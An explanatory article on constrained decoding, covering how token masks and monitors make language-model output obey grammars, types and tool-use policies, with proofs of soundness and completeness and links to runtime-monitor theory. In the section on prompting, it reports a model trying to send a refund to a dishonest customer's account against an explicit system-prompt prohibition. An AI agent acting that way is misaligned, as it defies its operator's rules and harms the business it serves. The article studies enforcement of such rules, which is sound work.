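# Formal guarantees that constrained decoding never produces forbidden outputs

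## How rules are imposed on a language model's output

Constrained decoding is a family of methods for making a language model's output obey a formal rule. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time. Before each piece, a constrained decoder removes any candidates that would break the rule. Programmers use it mostly when software will read the output, such as a database query, a record in the data format JSON, source code, or a command that an automated agent will carry out. In these cases, a missing bracket that a person could overlook makes a parser reject the whole text.

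Because the removal follows a fixed procedure, we can prove theorems about it, and some of them hold for every model, good or bad. But these theorems guarantee less than they seem to. A model that writes under no rule is a useful starting point for understanding their limits.

### Writing one token at a time

The pieces are tokens: whole words, parts of words or single characters, all from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, gives the usual size of that list as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. From the text so far the model computes a score for every token on the list, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into positive probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole text is then a product with one factor per token, as Aboulalaâ (2026) sets out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*:

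P(x₁ x₂ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. The vocabulary includes an end token, which adds no text and finishes the output when chosen. Its probability is also a factor. For example, an output of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, followed by an end token with probability 0.9, has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18.

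The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the decoder uses these probabilities to choose one. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable token, which is fast but can miss the most probable text. For example, suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the most likely continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces a text with probability 0.30, while the best text starting with B has probability 0.36.

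Beam search partly solves this problem. It extends several unfinished texts in parallel and keeps only the highest-scoring few. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the score as the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities. If beam search kept two texts, it would find the better answer in the example above. It can still lose the best text, because it may discard a text with a low early score before later tokens improve its ranking.

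Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, rather than searching for the best text, so each complete text appears with exactly the probability given by the product formula. Decoders often trim the list of tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a threshold, commonly between 0.9 and 0.95. According to Aboulalaâ, sampling of this kind is the norm in conversational systems as of 2026, and beam search has disappeared from them. Beam search is still used in research on constrained decoding, where the goal is often to find a high-probability output that fits the rule.

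### The mask

Suppose three tokens are possible at some step, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rule disallows the first. The mask sets that token's probability to zero. The other two probabilities add up to 0.5, so the decoder divides each by 0.5 and gets 0.6 and 0.4. It then chooses between the two tokens, greedily or at random, and appends the chosen token to the text. The model computes new probabilities, the decoder masks them again, and the loop continues until the decoder chooses the end token.

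Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, write the mask as adding zero to an allowed token's score and minus infinity to a disallowed token's score, which the softmax turns into a probability of exactly zero. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, get the same effect by checking each token after drawing it. If the token fails, the decoder sets its probability to zero, rescales the others and draws again. In the example, the token with probability 0.3 is drawn first with probability 0.3, or after one rejected draw with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, for a total of 0.6, the same as with the mask. This method usually requires checking only a handful of tokens instead of the whole vocabulary.

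Constrained decoding requires a way to tell which tokens to disallow. The rule defines only the permitted language, which is the set of complete outputs it allows. Every other output is forbidden. During generation, the decoder has only a partial output, called a prefix. The useful test is whether the prefix is completable, meaning that at least one continuation turns it into a permitted output.

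A prefix can look wrong and still be completable. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of writing a sum of odd integers whose total is even. The text 5+7 is permitted. The prefix 1+2 looks wrong because 2 is even, but further digits can turn the 2 into 221, and 1+221 is a correct answer. The prefix 1+2+ cannot be completed, because the second plus sign ends the number at 2. After 1+2, then, the mask must remove the plus sign but may leave the digit 2.

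Constrained decoding needs a monitor, a procedure that checks whether a prefix can be completed into a permitted output. Ordinary checking software such as a compiler can't do this, because it checks finished programs and, as Mündler and colleagues point out, treats a valid partial program as an error. For each candidate token, the mask applies the monitor to the prefix with that token added, and sets the token's probability to zero if the monitor rejects the result. The mask allows the end token only when the text so far is already a permitted output, since a prefix that can be completed may still be incomplete.

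Monitors come in different qualities. An exact monitor accepts precisely the completable prefixes. A permissive one accepts all of them and some others besides, so the decoder can wander into a prefix that no continuation will save. A strict monitor accepts only completable prefixes but misses some, and so puts certain permitted outputs out of reach. For the decoder as a whole there are two further terms: it is sound if every output it returns is permitted, and complete if it can return every permitted output. (Much of the literature, Nagy and colleagues included, uses "sound" and "complete" for monitors as well, and the two uses are easy to mix up: their complete monitor may be permissive, their sound one may be strict.)

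### What a rule can look like

The simplest rule is a list of forbidden words or punctuation marks. If the list contains "the" and the comma, for example, the permitted language is the set of all texts that contain neither.

A regular expression describes a pattern of characters. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) gives the example `[a-z][a-z0-9_]{2,30}`, which matches one lower-case letter followed by 2 to 30 characters, each a lower-case letter, a digit or an underscore. A model that had to produce an identifier for a street address wrote `888_7th_avenue`, which represents the address faithfully but breaks the pattern because it starts with a digit. The pattern would have accepted `building_888_7th_avenue`.

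Grammars build texts out of parts that may contain further parts of the same kind. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy grammar in which an expression is a 0 or a 1, optionally followed by a plus sign and another expression. This grammar permits 1+0+1 and forbids 0++. A regular expression could also define these expressions, but a grammar is needed for brackets nested to unlimited depth, which no regular expression can match.

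A type system checks what the names in a program stand for as well as the form of the text. In a TypeScript example from Mündler and colleagues, a model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` holds a number but the function `parseInt` requires a string. Continuing with `, 10)` is grammatical but passes a number to the function, while continuing with `.toString()` converts the number to a string first. CodeLlama 34B chose `, 10)` when only the grammar constrained it. In the researchers' tests, failed type checks caused on average 94% of the compilation errors in model-written TypeScript, and syntax errors caused 6%.

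Finally, a rule may govern a sequence of actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies customer-service agents, language models that act by writing calls to software tools. Under one temporal rule, the agent may look up an order only after it has identified the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. The same call is therefore permitted or forbidden depending on what came before it and on the contents of a database.

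### Asking, training and retrying

Instead of enforcing a rule with a mask, a developer can state it in the prompt. This works fairly well, but it doesn't make any output impossible. *One Token Away from Collapse*, a 2026 paper on small chat models, reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct avoided the word "the" in 92.5% of 120 responses when told to, but avoided colons in only 65.8%, largely because it kept writing headings of the form "Step 1:". Larger models do better at trivial prohibitions but still break rules that are intricate or that the user pushes against. Kamath and colleagues found that, without enforcement, conformance to their tool-use policies was 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to an account named by a dishonest customer, although the system prompt expressly prohibited it.

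Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the wanted behaviour, has the same limitation because the softmax gives every token with a finite score a positive probability. Training can make a bad token arbitrarily unlikely, but some chance of drawing it remains. *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that prompting, fine-tuning and reweighting move probability around within the support, the set of tokens with non-zero probability, and that only a mask takes tokens out of it. Top-k and top-p sampling do shrink the support, but they do so by rank, which doesn't help when the forbidden token is the most likely one. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, when set to write in a specialised language called TileLang, repeatedly used the name `T.Buffer` from a neighbouring language instead of TileLang's `T.Tensor`.

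Another approach, which statisticians call rejection sampling, is to let the model finish, check the output, and start again if it fails. Unlike a prompt, this gives a guarantee, because nothing leaves the system without passing the check. The number of attempts needed depends on the completion probability, which is the chance that the unconstrained model, continuing from a given prefix, will produce a permitted output. If that probability is G at the start, the expected number of attempts is 1/G, as *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) states. Parys and colleagues put the share of acceptable outputs below 1% in many structured domains, which means more than a hundred full-length attempts per success on average.

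Retrying succeeds far more often with everyday data formats, and many production systems rely on it. Verma measured such a system in August 2026 with nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The prompt stated the required format, a program checked each answer, and a failed answer led to at most three further attempts with the error message attached. The share of failed attempts ranged from 3.5% for one GPT-5.6 model to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 948 of 973 runs eventually finished. Haiku accounted for 24 of the 25 unfinished runs. In all of them the model kept exceeding a length limit, which the early error messages had not mentioned because the checker had stopped at a formatting fault on the outside of the answer. A mask would have prevented the formatting fault at the first token. The checker would still have been needed, because the schema language that common masking tools read cannot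 express some conditions in such systems, such as a requirement that two fields agree with each other.

### Three promises

A supplier who says that a decoder "guarantees valid output" can mean any of three things. The first is soundness, which means that the decoder never returns a forbidden output. The second is that it always returns a permitted output. The third concerns which permitted output it returns. In one version, the decoder returns the most probable permitted output. In the other, it samples from the permitted outputs using the model's probabilities, rescaled to sum to one.

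None of these guarantees follows from the others, so each needs its own proof. For example, a decoder that never returns anything is sound. A more realistic case is a masked decoder that keeps opening brackets, where every prefix can be completed but the text never ends. Alpay and Senturk prove soundness for masked decoding with an exact monitor, but only for outputs that finish with the end token. Their proof doesn't cover outputs that are cut off, which occur in practice because every deployed decoder has a token budget, a maximum number of tokens. An output that reaches the maximum may stop in the middle of a value.

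A proof that a decoder always returns a permitted output has to account for the token budget. In *Stay Within Your Bounds*, Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) give such a proof for grammars. They prove separately that every returned output is permitted, without further conditions, and that the decoder returns an output if its own estimate of the distance from the starting point to a permitted output fits within the budget. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) attaches a similar condition to the guarantee for a mask that takes the remaining budget into account. The condition is unavoidable because no decoder can return a permitted output when even the shortest one exceeds the budget.

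Returning each permitted output with the right probability is harder than excluding forbidden ones. Rejection sampling gets the probabilities exactly right, as *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes, but there is no bound on how long it takes. Verma's system loses this exactness because it adds an error message between attempts, so each attempt starts from a different prompt. Masking takes little computation but gets the probabilities wrong. Alpay and Senturk construct a case with only two permitted outputs, "a" and "ba". The model begins with "a" with probability 0.6 and "b" with probability 0.4, then completes a permitted output one time in ten after "a" and one time in a hundred after "b". Rejection sampling would return "ba" about 6% of the time. Masking returns it 40% of the time, because both first tokens can begin a permitted output and the mask therefore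 leaves their probabilities unchanged.

Repairing this exactly is intractable in general. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that finding the most probable complete output is NP-hard, even with no rule imposed. This means that no fast general method exists unless many other problems thought to be intractable also have one. The paper also proves that computing the total probability needed for exact sampling is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, even for a rule as simple as "exactly this many tokens long". Both results describe the worst case over all models whose next-token probabilities are quick to compute, so they don't rule out methods such as A* search. A* explores the partial outputs with the best estimated total score first and, if the estimate meets certain conditions, can prove that the output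 it has found is the best one.

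## Why a correct mask never lets a forbidden string through

Of the three guarantees, soundness is the easiest to prove, and the proof requires no facts about the language model. To illustrate the proof, suppose texts contain only the letters a and b, and a text is permitted exactly when it ends in a and doesn't contain bb. Then a, ba and aba are permitted, while ab, abba and the empty text are forbidden.

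### A mask for a two-letter language

To apply this rule, the decoder has to keep track of only the last letter it wrote. A finite automaton can do this, using a fixed number of states and moving between them as it reads each letter. This one begins in a state called Start. An a takes it to state A, and a b takes it to state B. But if it is already in B, another b completes the pair bb and takes it to a fourth state, Dead, which it can never leave.

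Assume that each token is a single letter, so the decoder chooses between a, b and the end token. The mask then depends only on the state:

| State | Text so far | a | b | End token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | empty | allowed | allowed | removed |
| A | no bb, ends in a | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| B | no bb, ends in b | allowed | removed | removed |

In Start and B, the text is not yet permitted, but adding an a would make it permitted. A prefix is therefore completable exactly when it doesn't contain bb, and the mask keeps the automaton out of Dead.

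Suppose the model always assigns probability 0.3 to `a`, 0.6 to `b` and 0.1 to the end token. In state A, the mask changes nothing. In Start, it removes the end token, which leaves `a` with 1/3 and `b` with 2/3. In B, it removes `b` and the end token, so the decoder has to write `a` even though the model put most of its probability on `b`.

### The theorem and its proof

For rules written as grammars, Alpay and Senturk prove that every text the decoder finishes with the end token is permitted. The proof uses the mask's two conditions, which allow an ordinary token only if the resulting prefix can still be completed into a permitted text, and the end token only if the text is already permitted.

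The proof is by induction on the number of tokens. The decoder starts with an empty prefix, which is completable as long as the rule permits at least one text. If the prefix is completable after some number of tokens, it is still completable after one more, because the mask removes every token that would make it impossible to complete. So the prefix is completable at every step. The mask allows the end token only if the text is already permitted, so every finished text is permitted.

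This argument doesn't depend on the model's probabilities. A badly trained model or a hostile prompt can change which allowed token is most likely, but neither can bring back a token whose probability the mask has set to zero. The argument also doesn't depend on how the grammar is written. Alpay and Senturk show that two grammars that permit the same language produce the same mask after every prefix.

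The mask's condition on the end token alone guarantees that every finished text is permitted. The condition on ordinary tokens keeps the decoder out of dead ends, because from a completable prefix it can always choose either the end token or a token that leads towards a permitted text.

Neither condition guarantees that the decoder finishes. With the probabilities above, greedy decoding writes b, then the forced a, and repeats this pair forever, because the end token is never the most likely choice. Every prefix is completable, but if a token budget stops the decoder after five letters, the output is babab, which is forbidden. Sampling from the same model eventually finishes, because it has a one in ten chance of ending each time it reaches state A.

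### What a faulty monitor does

The theorem assumes an exact monitor, but real monitors often accept prefixes that can't be completed or reject ones that can. For example, a permissive monitor might ignore the newest letter when checking for bb, and so detect the pair one step late. It accepts every completable prefix, but it also accepts abb. At the next step it rejects both abba and abbb, and the end token is unavailable because abb is forbidden. The mask has removed every token, so the decoder must backtrack or fail.

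A programmer can easily build a strict monitor by accident if they run a checker for finished texts on each prefix. The checker rejects b, ab and aab because none ends in a. The decoder can then never write a b, so its only possible outputs are a, aa, aaa and so on. The decoder is sound because all of these are permitted, but it can't produce ba or aba, which are also permitted.

### A general algorithm with a final check

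Nagy and colleagues describe constrained decoding in a more general form, which covers greedy decoding, sampling and search. Their algorithm keeps a worklist of token sequences, each with its probability, and works as follows:

1. Put the empty sequence on the worklist with probability 1.
2. As long as the worklist is not empty, take one sequence off it.
3. If the sequence ends with the end token, test the text before that token against the rule. Return the text if it passes, and discard the sequence if it fails.
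4. If the sequence has no end token, run the monitor on it. If the monitor accepts, put every one-token extension on the worklist, each with its probability multiplied by the model's probability for the new token. If the monitor rejects, discard the sequence.
5. If the worklist runs out, report failure.

The decoding strategy determines only which sequence comes off the worklist in step 2. The monitor checks a sequence only when it comes off the list, so it never has to examine extensions that the strategy ignores.

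In one run on the two-letter rule, the algorithm first removes the empty sequence and adds its extensions a, b and the end token. The strategy takes b, which the monitor accepts, and then bb, which the monitor rejects. It next takes ba, and then ba followed by the end token. The text ba passes the test in step 3, so the algorithm returns it.

The soundness lemma for this algorithm requires only that the test in step 3 never pass a forbidden text. The decoder is then sound even if the monitor is wrong, because the algorithm returns text only in step 3, after the text has passed the test. A monitor that accepted every prefix would still give a sound decoder, but the decoder would waste much of its computation on texts that could never pass the test.

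A final test is usually much easier to write than a monitor. For a programming language, the test can be the ordinary compiler, which many people have already tested, whereas the monitor is often new code. Some rules can only be checked exactly with a final test. Nagy and colleagues point out that no exact monitor can exist for their type-checking problem, although a checker for finished programs does.

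The lemma covers only what the algorithm returns. Many applications stream their output, displaying each token as soon as the model writes it. If the final test then fails, the user has already seen the text, and only the monitor restricted what they saw. With an exact monitor, a user of the two-letter system might be left with the unfinished string ab but would never see bb. With the permissive monitor described above, the user could see abb.

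One compromise is to release the text in pieces. *SentGuard* (2026) checks chat responses for harmful content at sentence boundaries, so that the user doesn't see unverified text. According to the paper, a check on the whole response has the full context but comes too late to intervene, while a check after every token often has to judge incomplete text. SentGuard's checker is a trained model, so there is no proof that the sentences it passes are harmless.

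### Which permitted outputs remain reachable

A decoder is fully complete if it can return every permitted output. Few practical decoders are, because the decoding strategy excludes many texts before any rule applies. Greedy decoding can return only one text for a given prompt, and top-k sampling never draws a token ranked below k.

Nagy and colleagues therefore use a relative standard. A constrained decoder is complete up to a strategy if it is at least as likely to return each permitted text as the strategy would be without the constraint. They prove this for top-k and top-p sampling, provided that the monitor accepts every completable prefix, so it may be exact or permissive but not strict.

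Suppose the unconstrained sampler writes a permitted text. The finished text completes every prefix in that run, so the monitor accepts every step. At each step, the constrained decoder first draws a token just as it would without the constraint. If the monitor rejects that token, the decoder draws again, which can only raise the probability of drawing the token needed for the permitted text.

The argument depends on drawing a token before checking it against the rule. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.85, 0.08 and 0.07, the rule disallows the last, and top-p sampling uses a threshold of 0.9. Without the constraint, the sampler keeps the first two tokens and draws the second about 9% of the time. If the decoder instead applies the mask first and rescales, the first token's probability rises to about 0.914, which exceeds the threshold. The sampler then keeps only the first token and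 cannot draw the second, even though the rule allows it. A system that masks before trimming can therefore lose permitted outputs even with an exact monitor.

Nagy and colleagues note in an appendix that greedy decoding meets the relative standard because it is top-k sampling with k equal to 1. If the greedy text was already permitted, the monitor leaves it unchanged. However, greedy decoding is not complete in the full sense.

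Beam search can fail to meet even the relative standard, because discarding a hopeless prefix makes room for another prefix. Suppose the beam holds two prefixes, and the candidates are bb with probability 0.36, ba with 0.24 and aa with 0.22. The best finished text starting with bb has probability 0.07, while ba and aa as finished texts have probabilities 0.12 and 0.19. Unconstrained beam search keeps bb and ba, and returns ba. The constrained search discards bb as hopeless, keeps ba and aa, and returns aa, although ba is still permitted. Here aa is more probable than ba, so losing this kind of completeness does not always make the output worse.

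### Two opposite meanings of "sound"

Papers define a sound monitor differently, so anyone comparing their guarantees has to check the definitions. For Nagy and colleagues, a monitor is sound if every prefix it accepts is completable. *SynCode* (2024), a widely cited system for grammar rules, uses the word for the reverse. Its soundness theorem is that the mask keeps every token that leaves the prefix completable. Its completeness theorem is that the mask keeps only such tokens, provided that the system looks far enough ahead in the grammar. The released version looks only one or two grammar symbols ahead, so the paper describes it as sound but incomplete, which makes it permissive in the terms used here.

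*AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) uses "sound" in two senses, one about the prefixes its system rejects and the other about those it accepts. The system generates C programs and uses an automatic logic solver to check whether a prefix can be completed. The solver can return yes, no or "unknown". The paper's soundness theorem states that when the solver returns no, no valid program begins with that prefix. But the paper also describes a cautious mode, which treats "unknown" as a no, as sound but incomplete. That mode can reject prefixes that have a valid completion, so "sound" here must refer to the prefixes the system accepts.

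| What the monitor guarantees | Nagy and colleagues | *SynCode* | Maghera and colleagues | Term used here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It accepts only completable prefixes | sound | complete | "sound", of the cautious mode | exact or strict |
| It accepts every completable prefix | complete | sound | "soundness", in the theorem | exact or permissive |

Each usage is reasonable by itself, because logicians call a procedure sound if its verdicts are true. Soundness rules out wrong acceptances if the verdict is "this prefix can be completed", and wrong rejections if the verdict is "this prefix cannot be completed".

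SynCode's soundness theorem rules out only the loss of good tokens, so it does not guarantee that outputs are grammatical. The paper states that its theorems do not guarantee that generation ends with a complete and correct text, and its algorithm returns whatever it has written when it reaches the token limit. Maghera and colleagues also offer a speculative mode, which accepts a prefix when the solver returns "unknown" and checks again once the prefix is longer. Until that check, the decoder may be extending a program that no continuation can make valid.

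### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Long before language models existed, security researchers studied a closely related question: what can a monitor guarantee if it can only watch a program and stop it? The answer relies on a distinction that Alpern and Schneider made precise in *Defining Liveness* (1985).

A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. Any run that violates it reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy it. "Never write bb" is a safety property. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens, and every partial run can be extended to satisfy it. "End in a" is a liveness property, because adding an a is always possible.

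Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. In their proof, the safety part is the smallest safety property that contains the original one. For a decoder, this part requires every prefix to stay completable, and an exact monitor enforces it. The condition on the end token enforces the rest of the rule, but only for texts that end.

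*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves that a monitor limited to stopping a program can enforce only safety properties. One example is a rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, one before the program first reads a file and one after, and it blocks every send in the second state. A monitor can enforce "never" rules of this kind on an agent's tool calls by blocking a forbidden call before it has any effect.

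A monitor can't enforce a rule that something must eventually happen. In Schneider's example, a seller has to provide a service once a customer has paid. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else after the payment, but it can't make the seller act, because the seller may stop. A monitor also can't enforce a waiting limit counted in seconds, because it can't stop the clock. It can enforce a limit counted in program steps by stopping the program before the limit passes.

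A constrained decoder can stop the text from ending, but Schneider's monitor can't stop a program from halting. The program may halt at any moment, so the monitor has to reject every prefix that would break the rule if the program stopped there. For "end in a", that means rejecting every prefix that ends in b, as the accidental strict monitor did. A decoder can accept the b because ending the text requires a token, which the mask can remove. But removing that token doesn't guarantee that the decoder will write an a. If the rule were only "end in a", the decoder could keep writing b until it reached its token limit.

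Schneider also shows that several monitors running together enforce all of their policies. This result holds only partly for decoders. Suppose one rule requires a text to end in "a" and another requires it to end in "b". Any prefix can be completed to satisfy either rule alone, so two exact monitors would both accept every prefix, but no text satisfies both rules. With the end-token conditions in place, the combined decoder is still sound, but it can never finish.

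### Holding text back

A monitor that can delay a program's actions can enforce more rules than one that can only stop them. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies edit automata, monitors that can suppress an action and insert it later. Such a monitor holds back doubtful actions and releases them once the whole sequence is valid. If every run is finite and doing nothing is acceptable, it can enforce any rule that a computer can check on finished runs.

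The final test in Nagy and colleagues' algorithm is strong for the same reason, since it holds back the entire text until the text has passed. A streaming decoder can do this in smaller steps. For the two-letter rule, it would hold back each b until the next a arrived, then display the two together. The visible text would then always be permitted, apart from the blank screen at the start. Smaller steps don't help with every rule. A JSON object is not valid until its last bracket, so the decoder would have to hold back the entire object. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) proves that a streaming filter of this general type exactly matches a specified buffered version, but only for a narrow policy written out in advance.

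A monitor can't postpone some actions. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide that the program should not have sent it. The same is true of many of an agent's tool calls, because the agent needs their results to continue. For these actions, a designer can replace a "must eventually" rule with a stricter "never" rule. For example, "log every refund eventually" can become "never issue a refund before logging it". A monitor can enforce the second rule by blocking the refund, but this also forbids harmless runs in which the log entry would have come a moment later.

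## Turning a rule about text into a mask over tokens

In the two-letter example, every token was a single letter, so the rule and the model used the same alphabet. In a real vocabulary, most tokens hold several characters, but developers still write rules about characters. The engine, the software that computes the mask, therefore has to translate between characters and tokens.

### Banning a token does not ban a word

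In SQL, the standard database query language, the command `DROP` can delete a table. Suppose a developer tries to block it by setting the probability of the token `DROP` to zero. The model can still write `DR` and then `OP`, and the database receives the same four letters. The word can be split at any or all of three places, so it has up to eight tokenizations (ways of dividing it into tokens), and the developer has removed only one.

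The rule therefore has to apply to the decoded text, meaning the characters of all the tokens joined together. To enforce "never write DROP", the monitor tracks how much of the word the text currently ends with. After `DR`, the mask removes `OP` and every longer token that begins with those letters. It leaves `O`, but if the model chooses `O`, the mask removes `P` at the next step. (SQL also accepts `drop` in lower case, so a real rule would have to cover that too.)

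One shortcut would be for the engine to allow only one standard tokenization of each text. Moskal, Nori and colleagues explain in *LLGuidance* that a tokenizer merges short pieces into longer ones in a fixed order, which gives every text a canonical tokenization. Models train almost entirely on canonical tokenizations but can produce others. Another shortcut is to make tokens end where units of syntax end, for instance between a function's name and the bracket after it.

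This second shortcut can change the answer. Koo, Liu and He (2024) show this with an invented example in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*. A model is choosing between the function calls `foo(123)` and `bar(456)`, each with two tokenizations. For `foo(123)`, the tokenization in which one token crosses the bracket scores 0.4, and the one that respects the boundary scores 0.2. For `bar(456)`, the scores are 0.1 and 0.3. The best output is `foo(123)`, but if tokens can't cross the boundary, `bar(456)` scores higher, 0.3 to 0.2. The model can still produce both texts, so a test of permitted and forbidden texts would miss this fault.

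### Combining two automata

Koo and colleagues allow every tokenization by combining the rule's automaton with a second one that describes the vocabulary. Their small example vocabulary consists of `f`, `oo`, `foo`, `for` and `food`. Suppose the rule permits one or more copies of "foo" followed by a "d", such as "food" and "foofood".

The first automaton reads characters and checks the rule. It moves from Start to state F on an f, then through two o's to state FOO. From there, another f takes it back to F, and a d takes it to End, the only state in which the text is permitted.

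The second is a transducer, an automaton that writes output as it reads. It has one loop for each token. On the loop for `food`, for example, it reads that single token, writes the characters f, o, o and d, and returns to its starting state. Given any sequence of tokens, it therefore writes their decoded text.

Composing the two means feeding the transducer's output into the rule's automaton. In practice, the engine takes each state of the rule's automaton, runs the characters of each token from there, and records where they lead:

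| State | `f` | `oo` | `foo` | `for` | `food` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | F | removed | FOO | removed | End |
| F | removed | FOO | removed | removed | removed |
| FOO | F | removed | FOO | removed | End |

Each row is the mask for one state. The decoder looks up its current state, excludes the tokens marked as removed, and moves to the state listed under the token it chooses. In the End state, only the end token remains. The construction needs no special case for the token `food`, which spans the boundary between the repeated part of the rule and the final d.

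The combined automaton accepts a token sequence exactly when its decoded text is permitted, because the transducer outputs the decoded text and the rule's automaton accepts exactly the permitted texts. To get an exact monitor, the engine must also delete any state from which no sequence of tokens leads to a permitted text. The soundness theorem then applies to tokens as it did to letters.

In Koo and colleagues' test of output format on a set of graduate-level questions, the share of correctly formatted answers rose from 9% to 100% for Gemma-2B and from 65% to 100% for Gemma-7B. But their proof does not cover one part of the working system. A rule such as "any character except a digit" allows nearly every token, so it would need more than 100,000 arrows from a single state. The system uses a ready-made mask instead. If a token fits both an ordinary arrow and a ready-made mask, or two such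 masks, the system chooses between them using a fixed and partly arbitrary order of preference. A wrong choice could make some permitted texts unreachable, but it would not let a forbidden one through.

### Completable in characters but not in tokens

Suppose the rule permits only the text "food", and the model has written the token `foo`. A character-level monitor accepts this prefix because a d would complete it. But the five-token vocabulary has no token for d alone, so the decoder has reached a dead end. Koo and colleagues mention a similar case in which a rule permits hexadecimal numbers, but the vocabulary contains only the digits 0 to 9 and not the letters a to f that hexadecimal also uses.

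This can't happen if every byte is a token. Computers store text in bytes, using one for an English letter and several for many other characters. If a prefix has a permitted completion, the decoder can always write it one byte at a time. Any prefix that can be completed in characters can therefore be completed in tokens, so the engine can check the decoded text without checking the vocabulary too. According to Moskal and colleagues, tokenizers do include all the single bytes.

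*GRID* (Arjmandi, 2026), which describes a commercial SQL engine, makes this an explicit condition of its completeness guarantee. Missing bytes in the vocabulary can make some permitted texts unreachable, but they don't affect soundness. The byte-by-byte argument also assumes that the engine accepts non-canonical tokenizations. An engine that accepted only the canonical one might reject `foo` followed by `d`, because the tokenizer would have merged them into `food`.

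### How engines avoid checking every token

A direct implementation would run the monitor on each of 100,000 or more tokens at every step. Moskal and colleagues put the time available at 0.1 to 10 milliseconds, since the mask should be ready by the time the model has computed its probabilities. One solution is to prepare the masks in advance, as in the table above. *Weave of Formal Thought* (2026) lists two widely used systems that take this approach: Outlines, which began with regular expressions, and SynCode.

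LLGuidance, the engine that Moskal and colleagues built at Microsoft Research, computes masks during generation. It arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same first bytes share a branch. For example, suppose the rule requires one or more digits and the tokens are `a`, `ab`, `an`, `and`, `ant`, `1`, `10`, `103`, `108`, `1e`, `1e1` and `1e2`. The engine first checks the byte `a`, which fails and rules out the first five tokens. It then accepts `1`, `10`, `103` and `108` with four checks, one for each new byte. A failed check on the `e` after `1` rules out the last three tokens, so the engine needs only six checks for all twelve.

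This composes the vocabulary with the rule in the same way, but only for the states that the decoder visits. LLGuidance's developers say that OpenAI had adopted it by May 2025 for the feature that makes its models follow a customer's data format. The serving systems vLLM and SGLang and the browser project Chromium also use it.

### Grammars need a stack

A pushdown automaton follows nested brackets by adding a stack to the finite automaton's fixed set of states. A stack is a list where items can be added or removed only at the top. After the JSON text `{"a":[1,2`, the stack holds an item for the curly bracket and, above it, one for the square bracket. The top item matches the token `]`, so `]` is allowed and `}` is not.

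Koo and colleagues show that the transducer also composes with a pushdown automaton, so one token can add or remove several stack items. For example, the token `]}` is allowed here because the top two items match it in order. If the text had begun with two square brackets, the top item would still match `]`, but the one below it would not match `}`, so the token would be forbidden.

The mask then depends on whether the automaton can reach an accepting state from its current state and stack after reading the token, which is a pushdown reachability problem. Unlike the states of a finite automaton, the possible stacks are unlimited in number. MLC's *Achieving Efficient Flexible Portable Structured Generation with XGrammar* (2024) calls it impractical to prepare a mask for each one. The XGrammar engine instead determines in advance whether to allow the tokens that don't depend on the deeper stack,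 and checks the rest during generation.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* that, for a deterministic pushdown automaton, a finite automaton can recognise the stacks that allow a given token. For the token `]}`, the finite automaton only needs to check that the top item on the stack is a square bracket and the next is a curly one. Their engine merges these small automata into one, which reads the current stack once and selects a prepared mask for the whole vocabulary. It computed masks 300 to 700 times faster than the best competing engine on programming languages, but preparation can take a long time for a complex grammar.

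A parser (the program that matches text to the grammar) can reach a point where it has met no error but cannot finish. Li and colleagues make the common assumption that this never happens, but Arjmandi shows how it can. His engine removes parts of the SQL grammar to suit each user's permissions, which can leave behind a rule that starts a phrase no remaining rule can finish. The engine therefore has to delete such rules and confirm that the reduced grammar still permits at least one text.

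### The same mask at different costs

Grammars that permit the same texts give the same masks, but they can require different amounts of work. Alpay and Senturk's example is the set of all texts made of the letters a and b. One grammar builds a text one letter at a time, and an engine can follow it with a fixed amount of work per letter. A second grammar builds a text by joining any two shorter ones, so it can derive the same text in many ways, such as five for "abab".

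Alpay and Senturk calculate that the letter at position t adds t(t − 1)/2 ways to split some part of the text in two, or 499,500 at the thousandth letter. They conclude that an engine for this grammar needs work of order t² at position t, and of order n³ for a text of n letters.

The bound relies on the strong assumption that the engine must keep every partial analysis of the text in a form it can list efficiently. A decoder that only needs a mask doesn't need most of this information. In this example, every letter and the end token are always allowed, so an engine that detected this could return the mask immediately. The bound is therefore a warning about how developers write grammars for general-purpose parsers, and doesn't show that masking is inherently slow.

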